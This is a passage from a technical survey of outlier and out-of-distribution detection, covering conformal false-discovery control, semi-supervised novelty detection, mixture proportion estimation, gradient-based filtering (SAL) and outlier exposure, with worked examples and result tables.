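| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The FDR is close to or below 20% on every dataset, while the power ranges from zero to almost 100%. ALOI has the lowest FDR, but only because the detector hardly ever flagged anything there. The correction removes little power on Shuttle but three quarters of it on Digits.

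Users can't measure this power without outliers like those they will encounter. Tong and colleagues similarly say that no optimality result for the second kind of error is possible for their threshold without assumptions on the distributions. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, warns that a weak score can give valid p-values that lead to few discoveries.

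### When the ID distribution changes

The false-alarm guarantee fails if the ID distribution drifts after calibration, because new ID inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. For example, if ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the detector flags values above 1.645, the false-alarm rate is 5%. The rate rises to 12.6% if the mean moves from 0 to 0.5, and to 26% if it moves to 1. The operator would see more flags, but couldn't tell from the number of flags alone whether the ID distribution had drifted or outliers had become more common.

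If we know how the distribution has changed, we can correct for it by giving more weight to calibration inputs of a kind that has become more common. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, prove that a weighted method of this sort controls the FDR in finite samples when the shift is known. *Almost Controlled* (2026) studies the simpler approach of applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to weighted conformal p-values and gives a limiting case with an FDR of about 11.1% at a nominal level of 10%. This excess is small compared with what uncorrected drift can cause.

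Outliers in the calibration set usually do less damage to the guarantee. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are outliers that score below every ID input. At a = 0.05, the detector then flags only about 2% of new ID inputs, but it also misses outliers it would otherwise catch. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that contamination tends to make the test flag too few inputs in practice. Deleting every suspicious calibration input also removes unusual ID inputs, which raises the false-alarm rate. The paper instead labels a small number of the suspicious inputs, for example 50, to check whether they are outliers.

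### Adding guarantees on power or selection

Any guarantee on power needs some information about the outliers, and unlabeled test inputs are one source. In *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) train the score on test inputs as well as ID data, but the training algorithm does not distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs. This symmetry keeps the p-values valid however poor the score is. They also prove that the power is optimal if the learned score ranks inputs by the ratio of the outlier density to the ID density, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma would suggest.

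*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses side information, such as the hour at which each input arrived, to give more weight to test inputs from hours when outliers seem common. Because this treats test inputs unequally, the method pairs each one with a fresh ID input that receives the same weight. If the test input is also ID, either member of the pair is equally likely to look more unusual. The number of pairs in which the fresh input looks more unusual can therefore be used to estimate the number of false alarms. If, beyond some threshold, the test input looks more unusual in 60 pairs and the fresh input in two, the estimated share of false alarms is (1 + 2)/60, or 5%.

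This controls the FDR in finite samples but requires one extra ID input for every test input. The main power theorem shows that the weighted method finds, on average, at least as many outliers as an unweighted one when both use the ideal threshold for the same FDR. It assumes that the weights are higher where outliers are more common and that the outliers' p-values meet a condition on the shape of their distribution. An extension to thresholds computed from the data also assumes that outliers almost always look more unusual than their ID partners. Both guarantees are relative to the unweighted method, which may itself have little power. In an experiment on network traffic with 1,000 attacks, grouping the data by working hour increased the number of attacks found, especially when attacks made up a smaller share of the traffic.

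*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) chooses the threshold directly to maximize power subject to a limit on the FDR. It addresses a related problem, conformal selection, which aims to pick test inputs whose unknown outcome exceeds some value. The developer has past examples with known outcomes, including some of the kind to be selected. For outlier detection, the developer would therefore need outliers that represent future ones. The power is also optimal only for the given score, so a better score might still increase it.

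Choosing among several detectors creates a further problem. If a user runs ten of them on the test set and keeps the one with the most flags, this choice favours detectors that produced many false alarms by chance. Lee and colleagues avoid this by replacing p-values with e-values, which are nonnegative numbers with an average of at most 1 for ID inputs. For a fixed threshold, x gets the e-value

(n + 1) / (1 + number of the n reference inputs beyond the threshold)

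if it lies beyond the threshold itself, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that R of the n + 1 inputs, including x, lie beyond it. An ID input x is one of them with probability R/(n + 1) and then gets the value (n + 1)/R, so the average is 1. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values controls the FDR however they depend on one another, and the paper shows that its e-values remain valid after data-driven model selection. The method also uses all the ID data for both training and calibration, which helps when such data are scarce. Its advantage in power is an experimental result, with tests on simulated data and on malicious prompts to language models, and not a theorem.

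Users may also want to decide how many inputs to flag after seeing the results. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms, and these bounds hold simultaneously for many possible choices. An analyst can compare the 20, 50 and 100 most suspicious inputs and keep the longest list with an acceptable bound. Each outlier may come from a different, arbitrary distribution, but the ID test inputs must follow the same distribution as the calibration data. If the score can't separate the outliers from ID inputs, the bounds remain valid but may be too high for any list to be acceptable.

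## Learning from unlabeled data that contain outliers

The unlabeled inputs that a detector receives in use may include outliers, which provide information about the outlier distribution Q that ID data cannot. Suppose the learner has n inputs from the ID distribution P and m unlabeled inputs from the mixture (1 − π)·P + π·Q. Here the unlabeled inputs help train the detector, whereas some other theories use unlabeled test inputs to certify a classifier's predictions. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, proposed training a classifier to tell the two samples apart, as if every unlabeled input were an outlier. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) developed the theory in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*.

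### The mixture as a second class

Treating every unlabeled input as an outlier sounds wrong, since most of them may be ID inputs. But let p and q be the densities of P and Q, and let w be the density of the mixture. Then

w(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π·q(x)/p(x).

If π is above zero, w(x)/p(x) increases with q(x)/p(x), so both ratios rank all inputs in the same order. The Neyman–Pearson test flags the inputs with the highest q/p, which are therefore also the inputs with the highest w/p. The learner can estimate w/p from its two samples without knowing π.

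For example, with π = 0.1, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power flags

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%

of the mixture. Among detectors with the same false-alarm rate, the one that flags most of the mixture also catches most outliers. The learner can measure the 5% and the 12.5%, but needs π to calculate the power. If π were 0.2, the same measurements would imply a power of 42.5%, and if it were 0.5, only 20%.

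Small errors on the mixture become large errors on outliers. At π = 0.1, a detector that flags 11.5% of the mixture instead of 12.5% has 70% power instead of 80%. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee therefore contains a factor of 1/π. Their algorithm searches a hypothesis class of VC dimension V for the detector that flags most of the unlabeled sample, while flagging at most slightly more than a fraction a of the ID sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, its power is below the best in the class by at most a constant times

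(1/π)·(εₙ + εₘ), where εₖ = √( (V·ln k + ln(1/δ)) / k ).

By this bound, the same accuracy takes roughly 100 times as much data at π = 0.01 as at π = 0.1.

The bound holds for every P and Q, provided the class contains a best detector at each exact false-alarm rate, which randomization can ensure. So if π stays above some known minimum, finite VC dimension is again enough, as in supervised learning.

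This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which assume that two domains with the same P produce the same training data. Here, a change in Q also changes the unlabeled sample. In the earlier example with P uniform on [0, 1] and π = 0.4, a learner could not tell from ID data which of ten equal intervals contained the outliers. But of 1,000 unlabeled inputs, about 460 fall in that interval and about 60 in each of the others. The gap construction of Garov and Chaudhuri, with all outliers on a single point, becomes easy too, because at π = 0.1 about 100 of 1,000 unlabeled inputs are copies of that point.

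Fixing the false-alarm rate also avoids the conflict between different outlier shares. Minimizing Fang and colleagues' risk would still require knowing π, because the best detector under that risk flags x when w(x)/p(x) exceeds 2(1 − π).

### Experiments with few outliers or none

When π = 0, the two samples come from the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues used 18 standard classification datasets to test how performance declines as π approaches zero, with one class as ID inputs and the other as outliers. Their detector divides a kernel density estimate from the unlabeled sample by one from the ID sample. The comparison detector uses only the ID density. The table gives the AUC for four of the datasets.

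| Dataset | ID data only | π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
| Waveform | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| Banana | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| Thyroid | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.889 | 0.786 | 0.590 |

Unlabeled data help most where the ID density detects outliers poorly, as on Splice, where it does worse than chance. On Thyroid, the ID density already separates the classes almost perfectly, and the unlabeled sample has at most 38 inputs, so at π = 0.1 it contains no more than about four outliers.

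A hybrid method adds some uniformly distributed artificial points to the unlabeled sample. If there are no real outliers, this amounts to the level-set method of Steinwart and colleagues. If there are many real outliers, they outweigh the artificial points. On the Banana dataset at π = 0, adding one artificial point per unlabeled input raised the AUC from 0.540 to 0.919. Across the 18 datasets, hybrids had the best average rank at π = 0.1 and 0.2. The ratio without artificial points ranked above the ID density at π = 0.5 and below it at π = 0.

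### Estimating the outlier share

Garov and Chaudhuri suggested that a batch of unlabeled test inputs could be used to estimate π. Without further assumptions, this is impossible even with infinitely many inputs. A mixture with 10% outliers from Q is identical to one with 50% outliers from a distribution that is itself 80% P and 20% Q:

0.9·P + 0.1·Q = 0.5·P + 0.5·(0.8·P + 0.2·Q).

The usual remedy is to assume irreducibility, which means Q is not a mixture of P and some other distribution. Then q/p comes arbitrarily close to zero somewhere among the ID inputs, so the lowest value of w/p is 1 − π. Suppose P is uniform on [0, 1], Q is uniform on [0.5, 1.5] and π = 0.1. Half of ID inputs fall below 0.5, but only 45% of unlabeled inputs do, which gives π = 1 − 0.45/0.5 = 0.1. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.013.

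If irreducibility fails, the estimated proportion of outliers is too low. Let P be a standard normal distribution and Q a normal distribution with the same mean and twice the standard deviation. Then q is at least half of p everywhere, so an estimator that assumes irreducibility will report 5% outliers when there are 10%. More data will not correct this, and users cannot easily check the assumption because it concerns the unknown Q. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) points out that the assumption fails in several applications and gives a more general condition under which a correction removes the bias.

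Even when irreducibility holds, the estimate may converge arbitrarily slowly. Suppose P is standard normal and Q is the same distribution shifted up by 0.5. The ratio q/p tends to zero in the lower tail, but it falls to 10% only about 4.4 standard deviations below the ID mean, and fewer than one in 100,000 ID inputs lie below that point. An estimator would need data from that region to separate the two components.

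Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, proved a convergence rate under a stronger assumption. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) describes one such assumption, that there is an anchor set. This is a region that contains ID inputs but no outliers, such as the interval below 0.5 in the uniform example. Under this assumption, the error is of order √(log N / N), where N is the size of the smaller sample. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embeddings of Distributions* gives an efficient algorithm with proven rates under its own assumptions on the distribution. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) instead derives finite-sample guarantees from conditions on the classifier that separates the known class from the unlabeled data.

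A lower bound on π needs none of these assumptions. If a detector flags a fraction F of the mixture and a fraction a of ID inputs, then

π ≥ (F − a)/(1 − a),

because the mixture must contain enough outliers to explain the additional flags. With F = 12.5% and a = 5%, at least 7.9% of the mixture must be outliers. If these figures come from testing a fixed detector on 10,000 new inputs from each distribution, a standard allowance for sampling error lowers the bound to 4.8%, with 95% confidence. A positive bound is evidence that the stream contains outliers.

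However, Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound on π holds for all distributions. Suppose outliers follow the ID distribution P, except that they never fall in a region with one billionth of the ID probability. Irreducibility holds, but samples of ordinary size look the same whether π is 0 or 1, so no test can certify without assumptions that a stream is free of outliers.

### Filtering outliers with gradients

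For image classifiers, researchers usually train a neural network on the unlabeled data instead of estimating densities. Katz-Samuels and colleagues introduced this version of the problem in 2022 and called the unlabeled mixture "wild" data. Their method, WOODS, trains the network under constraints. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAL (Separate And Learn), which picks out likely outliers and then trains on them. SAL has five steps.

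1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID images. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and average these gradients.
2. For each unlabeled image, treat the classifier's predicted class as the true label, compute the gradient and subtract the ID average.
3. Find the unit vector v along which these differences are largest, measured by the sum of their squared projections. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of differences.
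4. Score each unlabeled image by its squared projection onto v. Images that score above a threshold T become candidate outliers. The user can set T so that, for example, 95% of ID images score below it.
5. Train a second classifier to separate the labelled ID images from the candidates.

For example, suppose the differences have two coordinates. Those of ID images have length at most 0.1, and those of outliers are all close to (3, 4). Then v is close to (0.6, 0.8), outliers score about 25, and ID images score at most 0.01.

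The theory assumes that the average gradient of the mixture differs from that of the ID data by more than ζ. The average score across the mixture is then at least about ζ². If the classifier fits ID images well, they contribute little to this average, so the outliers must have an average score of at least about ζ²/π.

Because ζ depends on π, a smaller π does not necessarily make outliers easier to find. If the average gradients of outliers and ID images are a distance G apart, the mixture's average lies π·G from the ID average. The bound ζ²/π is therefore at most π·G², which falls as outliers become rarer.

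### What the theorems guarantee

The separability theorem bounds the filter's errors. It requires a loss that is smooth in the parameters, a bounded parameter space, and the distance ζ for every classifier whose ID loss is low enough. Both samples must also be at least of the order of d, the number of parameters. With probability at least 0.9, the share of unlabeled ID images that the filter wrongly selects is then at most

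8β·R*/T plus terms that shrink as n and m grow,

where β measures the smoothness of the loss and R* is the lowest ID loss any classifier in the class can reach. The share of outliers that the filter misses is at most a quantity δ(T) plus further terms that shrink with the samples. According to the paper, δ(T) is zero if

ζ ≥ 2.011·√(8β·R*) + 1.011·√π.

According to the learnability theorem, with probability at least 0.89, the sum of the second classifier's losses on ID images and on outliers exceeds the lowest possible sum by an amount that depends on δ(T), R* and the sample sizes. If δ(T) and R* are both zero, this excess approaches zero as the sample sizes grow.

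The condition for δ(T) = 0 appears too weak. Suppose half of the outliers follow the ID distribution exactly. Any filter that selects few ID images must miss about half of the outliers, but the condition can still hold if the other half have large enough gradients. Multiplying the loss by 100 also makes the condition easier to meet when R* is zero, although it doesn't make outliers easier to separate.

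The problem seems to be that the proof divides the scores by their maximum M′ but does not divide the lower bound on their average. If outliers have an average score of μ, it follows only that the filter misses at most a fraction (M′ − μ)/(M′ − T) of them, which is small only if μ is close to M′. The learnability theorem also uses δ(T), so the problem affects its guarantee.

Another limitation is that networks often have more parameters than there are training images, which makes the samples too small for the theorems to give a useful numerical bound. The theorems are therefore more useful for explaining the design of SAL than for predicting its error rates.

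### Experiments with SAL

Du and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as ID data, with 25,000 labeled images for training and another 25,000 for the unlabeled mixture. They added outliers from one of five image collections at π = 0.1, trained a detector and tested it on other images from the same collection. At a 5% false-alarm rate, SAL missed an average of 1.9% of outliers across the five collections, compared with 7.8% for WOODS. The best method trained only on ID data missed 42.8%. The largest gain over WOODS was on photographs of places, where SAL missed 3.5% and WOODS missed 29.6%. SAL classified 73.7% of ID images correctly, compared with 76.0% for a standard classifier trained on all 50,000 labeled images.

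The filter is much less accurate than the final detector. With pictures of textures as outliers, the filter missed 30% of the outliers and selected 3.7% of the ID images in the mixture, so about a third of the candidates were ID images. The final detector still missed only 5.7% of new outliers. Blanchard and colleagues' argument makes this less surprising, since a second class can be useful even when 90% of it is ID inputs.

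In the same experiment at π = 0.5, the measured gradient distance was 2.49, well above the 0.71 that the condition requires if R* is close to zero, but the filter still missed 20% of outliers. Sampling error could explain this, but so could the missing factor.

Both stages matter. Replacing the projection onto v with GradNorm, an existing score based on the length of the gradient, raised the average share of missed outliers from 1.9% to 23.8%. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, using the filtering score as the detector instead of the second classifier raised the average from 0.7% to 16.9%.

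Outliers that resemble the ID data remain harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, SAL missed 24.5% of the outliers and WOODS missed 38.9%.

Several newer methods use the same mixture model. *LoD* (2025) assigns deliberately noisy labels to the unlabeled data and uses differences in loss to detect outliers. *Medix* (2025) identifies them with robust statistics of the gradients. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) applies a similar approach to language models. Its method, HaloScope, treats a model's unlabeled answers as a mixture of truthful and hallucinated ones, uses the model's internal representations to estimate which are which, and trains a classifier on those estimates.

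### When later outliers are different

The guarantees of Blanchard and colleagues and of SAL assume that future outliers come from the same distribution Q as those in the unlabeled sample. If they come from another distribution Q′, the ranking by w/p may be useless. In the example with ten intervals, a detector trained to flag the third interval misses every later outlier in the seventh. For outliers outside [0, 1], both p and w are zero, so the ratio is undefined and the result depends on how the classifier extrapolates.

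Du and colleagues tested such a change with CIFAR-10 as ID data. They trained SAL on a mixture whose outliers came from a collection of 300,000 random images, then tested it on the five usual collections. The table shows the share of outliers each method missed at a 5% false-alarm rate. KNN+, which uses distances to ID images in a network's feature space, did not use unlabeled data.

| Test outliers | KNN+, ID data only | SAL, same collection in the mixture | SAL, random images in the mixture |
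|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.0% | 0.02% | 4.9% |
| Places365 (places) | 24.7% | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 3.0% | 0.07% | 2.7% |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 11.2% | 0.01% | 3.5% |
| Textures | 9.7% | 0.9% | 11.6% |
| Average | 10.3% | 0.7% | 7.5% |

Most of the advantage over KNN+ disappears, and KNN+ does better on house numbers and textures. The comparison is not exact, because SAL trained for 50 epochs with random images but 100 with matching outliers, and KNN+ had twice as many labelled images. But random images are broad, and a narrower set of outliers might transfer less well. Even a change in image processing can matter. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, SAL missed 43% of outliers when it was trained on cropped Tiny ImageNet images and tested on resized ones.

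The artificial points in the hybrid method offer some protection because they train the classifier on regions where no outliers have appeared. Blanchard and colleagues note that these points don't have to be uniform and can follow any prior guess about outliers, including, in principle, examples gathered from another source. An operator can also retrain the detector on a newer unlabeled sample, but only after enough outliers of the new kind have arrived to affect w/p.

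## Training on auxiliary outliers

A developer can also train on outliers gathered from another source, such as the web. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) called this outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. For CIFAR classifiers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images, as the outliers, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR.

SAL learns from unlabeled mixtures that contain outliers from Q itself. Auxiliary outliers, however, are the same regardless of Q, so the impossibility theorems still hold, even for an algorithm with a large image collection built in. Any guarantee has to assume some link between the auxiliary outliers and Q.

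### What outlier exposure learns

The method trains a classifier to be accurate on ID inputs and unsure on auxiliary outliers. Let fₖ(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to class k of K, and let y be the correct class of an ID input. The loss is

average of −log f_y(x) over ID inputs + λ · average of −(1/K)·Σ log fₖ(x) over auxiliary outliers.

The ID part of the loss is smallest when the model gives the correct class probability 1, and the outlier part is smallest when it gives every class probability 1/K. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, so that the effect on ID accuracy was negligible. The detector then flags inputs whose highest class probability is low.

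With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, we can calculate the result exactly. Let u be the density of the auxiliary outliers and ηₖ(x) the true probability of class k for an ID input at x. The loss at x is then

−Σ (p(x)·ηₖ(x) + λ·u(x)/K)·log fₖ(x),

which is smallest when the fₖ are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms:

fₖ(x) = w·ηₖ(x) + (1 − w)/K, where w = p(x)/(p(x) + λ·u(x)).

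If the class of x is unambiguous, the highest class probability is w + (1 − w)/K, which rises with p/u. The detector therefore ranks unambiguous inputs by the ratio of the ID density p to the auxiliary-outlier density u. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ranking is optimal for detecting outliers drawn from u. Steinwart and colleagues' level-set reduction works the same way, but with uniform artificial points instead of web images.

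Ambiguous inputs disrupt this ranking. With K = 10 and λ = 0.5, an unambiguous input scores 0.70 where p and u are equal. An ID image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog scores at most 0.5, even if it resembles no auxiliary outlier.

The ratio p/u also reflects any difference between the two datasets, however superficial. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues had to process the auxiliary text to make it more like the ID text. Otherwise, the network could learn easy cues that separated the two datasets but did little to help detect other outliers.

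Where p and u are both zero, the score again depends on how the network extrapolates, which it often does well. A house-number classifier trained with only natural images as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. The table gives the average AUC over several outlier datasets that the researchers did not use for training or tuning.

| ID data | Highest class probability | After outlier exposure |
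|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 | 0.665 | 0.906 |

Outlier exposure also reduces a failure of generative models, which can assign higher likelihoods to outliers than to ID images. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, adding a penalty whenever an auxiliary outlier's likelihood was not at least a set margin below an ID image's. The AUC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758. The detector was still weak, since catching 95% of the house numbers meant wrongly flagging 87% of CIFAR-10 images.

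### Different outliers, same rule

In *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, Kalan and Kpotufe (2023) study when a detector trained on one kind of outlier is also optimal for another, given a fixed limit a on the false-alarm rate. Let p be the density of normal inputs. The best detector flags the inputs with the highest u/p if outliers follow u, and those with the highest q/p if they follow q. If the two ratios rank all inputs in the same order, the two detectors are identical at every a. Kalan and Kpotufe credit Scott (2019) with an earlier form of this observation and show that, for a single value of a, it is enough that both detectors flag the same region.

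Suppose ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution, auxiliary outliers a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, and real outliers one with mean 2 and variance 1. Then

u(x)/p(x) = exp(4x − 8) and q(x)/p(x) = exp(2x − 2).

Both ratios increase with x, so with a = 0.05 both give the rule "flag x above 1.645". This rule catches 99% of the auxiliary outliers and 64% of the real ones, and no other rule with the same false-alarm rate catches more of either.

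Ordinary classification, which minimizes the total number of errors, does not transfer in this way. With equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, the best threshold is 2 for the auxiliary outliers and 1 for the real ones. A threshold of 2 would miss half of the real outliers, while a threshold of 1 would miss 16%. A developer who trains on auxiliary outliers should therefore use them only to learn the ranking and set the threshold on ID data, for example with conformal p-values.

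The direction of the outliers matters much more than their distance. If the real outliers have mean −2 instead, the rule catches about one in 7,500. If they have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the best rule flags values above 1.96 or below −1.96 and catches 33% of the outliers, while the rule from the auxiliary outliers catches 21%.

Even when the optimal rules differ, the loss of power can be negligible. Kalan and Kpotufe give an example in which the real outliers have the same mean as the auxiliary ones but a smaller variance. Suppose both means are 2 and the standard deviations are 1 for the auxiliary outliers and 0.5 for the real ones. The optimal rule for the real outliers then accepts values above about 3.7, where the ratio q/p falls below the rule's cutoff of about 6. Using the auxiliary rule instead reduces power by only about 0.03 percentage points.

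The problem is harder when real outliers occur where there are neither ID inputs nor auxiliary outliers. Whether a detector flags or accepts this region does not affect its performance on the auxiliary outliers. Kalan and Kpotufe therefore consider only detectors that flag everything outside the ID support. This restores their result, but the learner must then know the ID support, and Garov and Chaudhuri's gap construction shows that a learner cannot generally determine it from a sample.

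### The outlier transfer exponent

Even if two outlier distributions share an optimal rule, a finite sample from one may reveal little about the other. In the Gaussian example, raising the threshold from 1.645 to 2 reduces power by only 1.3 percentage points against the auxiliary outliers but by 14 points against the real ones. Few auxiliary outliers lie near the threshold, so they provide little information about where it should be.

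Kalan and Kpotufe measure this with the outlier transfer exponent ρ. Let h* be the best detector in the hypothesis class for the auxiliary outliers. (If several are equally good, h* is the one that misses most real outliers.) For any other detector h, let Eₐᵤₓ(h) be the additional share of auxiliary outliers that h misses compared with h*, and let E(h) be the same for real outliers, with negative values counted as zero. The exponent is ρ if, for some constant C,

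E(h)^ρ ≤ C·Eₐᵤₓ(h)

for every h in the class whose false-alarm rate is at most slightly above a. A small ρ means that a detector close to optimal on auxiliary outliers is also close to h* on real ones. In the Gaussian example with threshold rules, ρ is 1 and C is about 15.

In an example from the paper, ID inputs are normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 1, real outliers are uniform on [0, 1], and auxiliary outliers have density ρ·x^(ρ−1) on the same interval. Each detector flags the inputs between some t and 1, and t = 0 is optimal for both kinds of outlier. A detector with t above 0 misses a fraction t of the real outliers but only t^ρ of the auxiliary ones. With ρ = 4, a detector that misses 1% of the auxiliary outliers misses 32% of the real ones.

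The main theorem is a lower bound on the error of every algorithm. Let the hypothesis class have VC dimension d ≥ 3, and suppose the learner has nₐᵤₓ auxiliary outliers and nₜ real ones. Let Δ be the additional share of real outliers that h* misses compared with the best detector for real outliers. For some distributions with these values of ρ and Δ, the expected excess share of missed real outliers is at least a constant times

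min{ Δ + (d/nₐᵤₓ)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/nₜ)^(1/2) }.

If Δ = 0 and d = 10, then, ignoring constants, 100 real outliers give the same error guarantee as 100 auxiliary outliers when ρ = 1, 1,000 when ρ = 2 and 100,000 when ρ = 4. If Δ is positive, only real outliers can bring the guaranteed error below Δ.

Users of outlier exposure usually have no real outliers. The bound then reduces to its auxiliary part, and neither Δ nor ρ can be estimated from the training data. Kalan and Kpotufe show that a learner with some real outliers can match the bound up to logarithmic factors without knowing either quantity. The learner trains one detector on the real outliers and another on the auxiliary ones, then chooses the second unless it misses noticeably more of the real outliers than the first.

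### Using a few real outliers

Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025), in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, turned this idea into a three-step algorithm that can train neural networks.

1. Train about a dozen detectors that give different weights to the auxiliary outliers, and adjust each until its false-alarm rate on the training data is close to a.
2. Find the detector that misses the fewest real outliers in the training sample. Keep every detector whose share of missed outliers is within 0.5/√nₜ of it, which is 7 percentage points for 50 real outliers.
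3. Among these, choose the detector that misses the fewest auxiliary outliers.

Detectors that rely on the auxiliary outliers should fail the second step if those outliers are irrelevant. If they are relevant, the third step uses them to choose between detectors that the small sample of real outliers cannot distinguish. The table shows the share of new outliers that each approach missed in tests with 50 real and 2,500 auxiliary outliers. The permitted false-alarm rate was 10% for missed debt payments and 5% elsewhere.

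| Outliers to detect | Auxiliary outliers | Real only | Auxiliary only | Pooled | Transfer algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain in one region | One other region | 29% | 40% | 39% | 26% |
| Heavy rain in one region | Two other regions | 26% | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| Heavy rain | Another continent | 40% | 70% | 72% | 37% |
| Missed debt payments, age 36 or under | Age 37 or over | 83% | 83% | 84% | 57% |
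| Gaussian outliers | Same distribution | 60% | 42% | 42% | 45% |

Training on auxiliary outliers alone performed very poorly for rain on another continent, but the transfer algorithm avoided this failure. When the two distributions were identical, the transfer algorithm did slightly worse than pooling because it does not assume that they are identical.

The paper proves a guarantee for an idealized version of the algorithm that minimizes a continuous loss. Its error bound is the smaller of an auxiliary bound and a real-outlier bound. This guarantee does not explain why the algorithm beat both separate approaches on four of the five tasks. The most striking case was debt payments, where each separate approach was barely better than flagging 10% of people at random.

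The constants are also large. At 85% confidence, the guarantee of protection against irrelevant auxiliary outliers is vacuous with fewer than about 470 real outliers, even for the simplest hypothesis class. For samples of 50, the evidence that the algorithm is safe comes from the experiments.

### Does diversity help?

Without real outliers, a natural strategy is to make the auxiliary set as broad as possible. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) try to justify this with a bound on a detector's error on test data. With M training inputs and probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most the sum of six terms:

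- the error on the training data;
- a "reducible error", which vanishes as the detector approaches an ideal one for the training distribution;
- a "distribution shift error", the largest disagreement on test data between an ideal detector for the training distribution and one for the test distribution;
- the complexity of the hypothesis class, which measures how well it can fit random labels;
- a sampling term, √(ln(1/δ)/(2M));
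- a constant β, four times the lowest test error in the class.

Diversity affects the bound through the distribution shift error. In the paper, one auxiliary set is more diverse than another if it covers all the same semantic classes and at least one more. Every ideal detector for the larger set is also ideal for the smaller one. The larger set leaves fewer ideal detectors, so the largest disagreement among them, and therefore the bound, cannot increase.

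This definition assumes much of the coverage that the theorem is meant to explain. Suppose the hypothesis class is flexible enough to contain a perfect detector and another that is correct on all the training regions but accepts everything else. The distribution shift error is then the share of test inputs that are outliers outside the auxiliary regions. If half of the test inputs are outliers and the auxiliary set covers 60% of those outliers, the error is 0.2. Adding a class to the auxiliary set reduces the error only if some of the test outliers belong to that class. The theorem cannot be used to compare an auxiliary set of a thousand dog breeds with one of fifty unrelated kinds of object, since neither set contains the other. It also doesn't explain why exposure to natural photographs helps a network detect emojis.

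The theorem also compares only upper bounds on the error, so the actual error could still rise as the set grows. Its proof uses networks of limited width but unlimited depth to ensure that one of them fits both the training and test distributions. Such networks can fit any labels on any finite sample, so the complexity term does not shrink with more data and the bound gives no useful numerical limit on the error.

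The experimental evidence for diversity is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The average area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for how rare outliers are, was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. They also found that 50,000 of the 80 million images worked nearly as well as the full set. Yao and colleagues varied the number of images and the number of categories separately. With 1,000 categories, using fewer images made little difference, but with a fixed number of images, using fewer categories made all the methods they tested considerably worse.

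### Synthetic outliers

When diverse outliers are hard to collect, a program can generate them, but simple methods do poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding noise to ID images did not help, because the network just learned to recognise the noise. They also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, training with the GAN's images raised the AUC from 0.881 to 0.896, and outlier exposure with collected images then raised it to 0.972.

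Newer methods alter collected outliers. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) changes the pixels of some auxiliary images in small steps that make the classifier more confident about them, then trains it to give low-confidence predictions on the altered images. Its theorem shows that, for linear detectors and a mixture of Gaussians, moving the synthetic outliers closer to the ID data lowers an upper bound on the detector's error, but it does not cover outliers that lie in another direction.

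Yao and colleagues instead average pairs of auxiliary images, giving more weight to the image that the network scores as less outlier-like. Assuming that an average of two classes belongs to neither, they argue that the averages make the set more diverse and so cannot raise their bound. But the theorem on diversity also requires every added input to be an outlier, which their argument does not establish. If ID inputs lie between −1 and 1 and auxiliary outliers lie at −3 and 3, the average of two outliers can be 0, and training on it would teach the detector to flag ID inputs. This seems less likely with photographs, where an average of two scenes rarely looks like a third.

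Yao and colleagues compared these methods on the same network. The table gives the share of outliers missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over six outlier collections.

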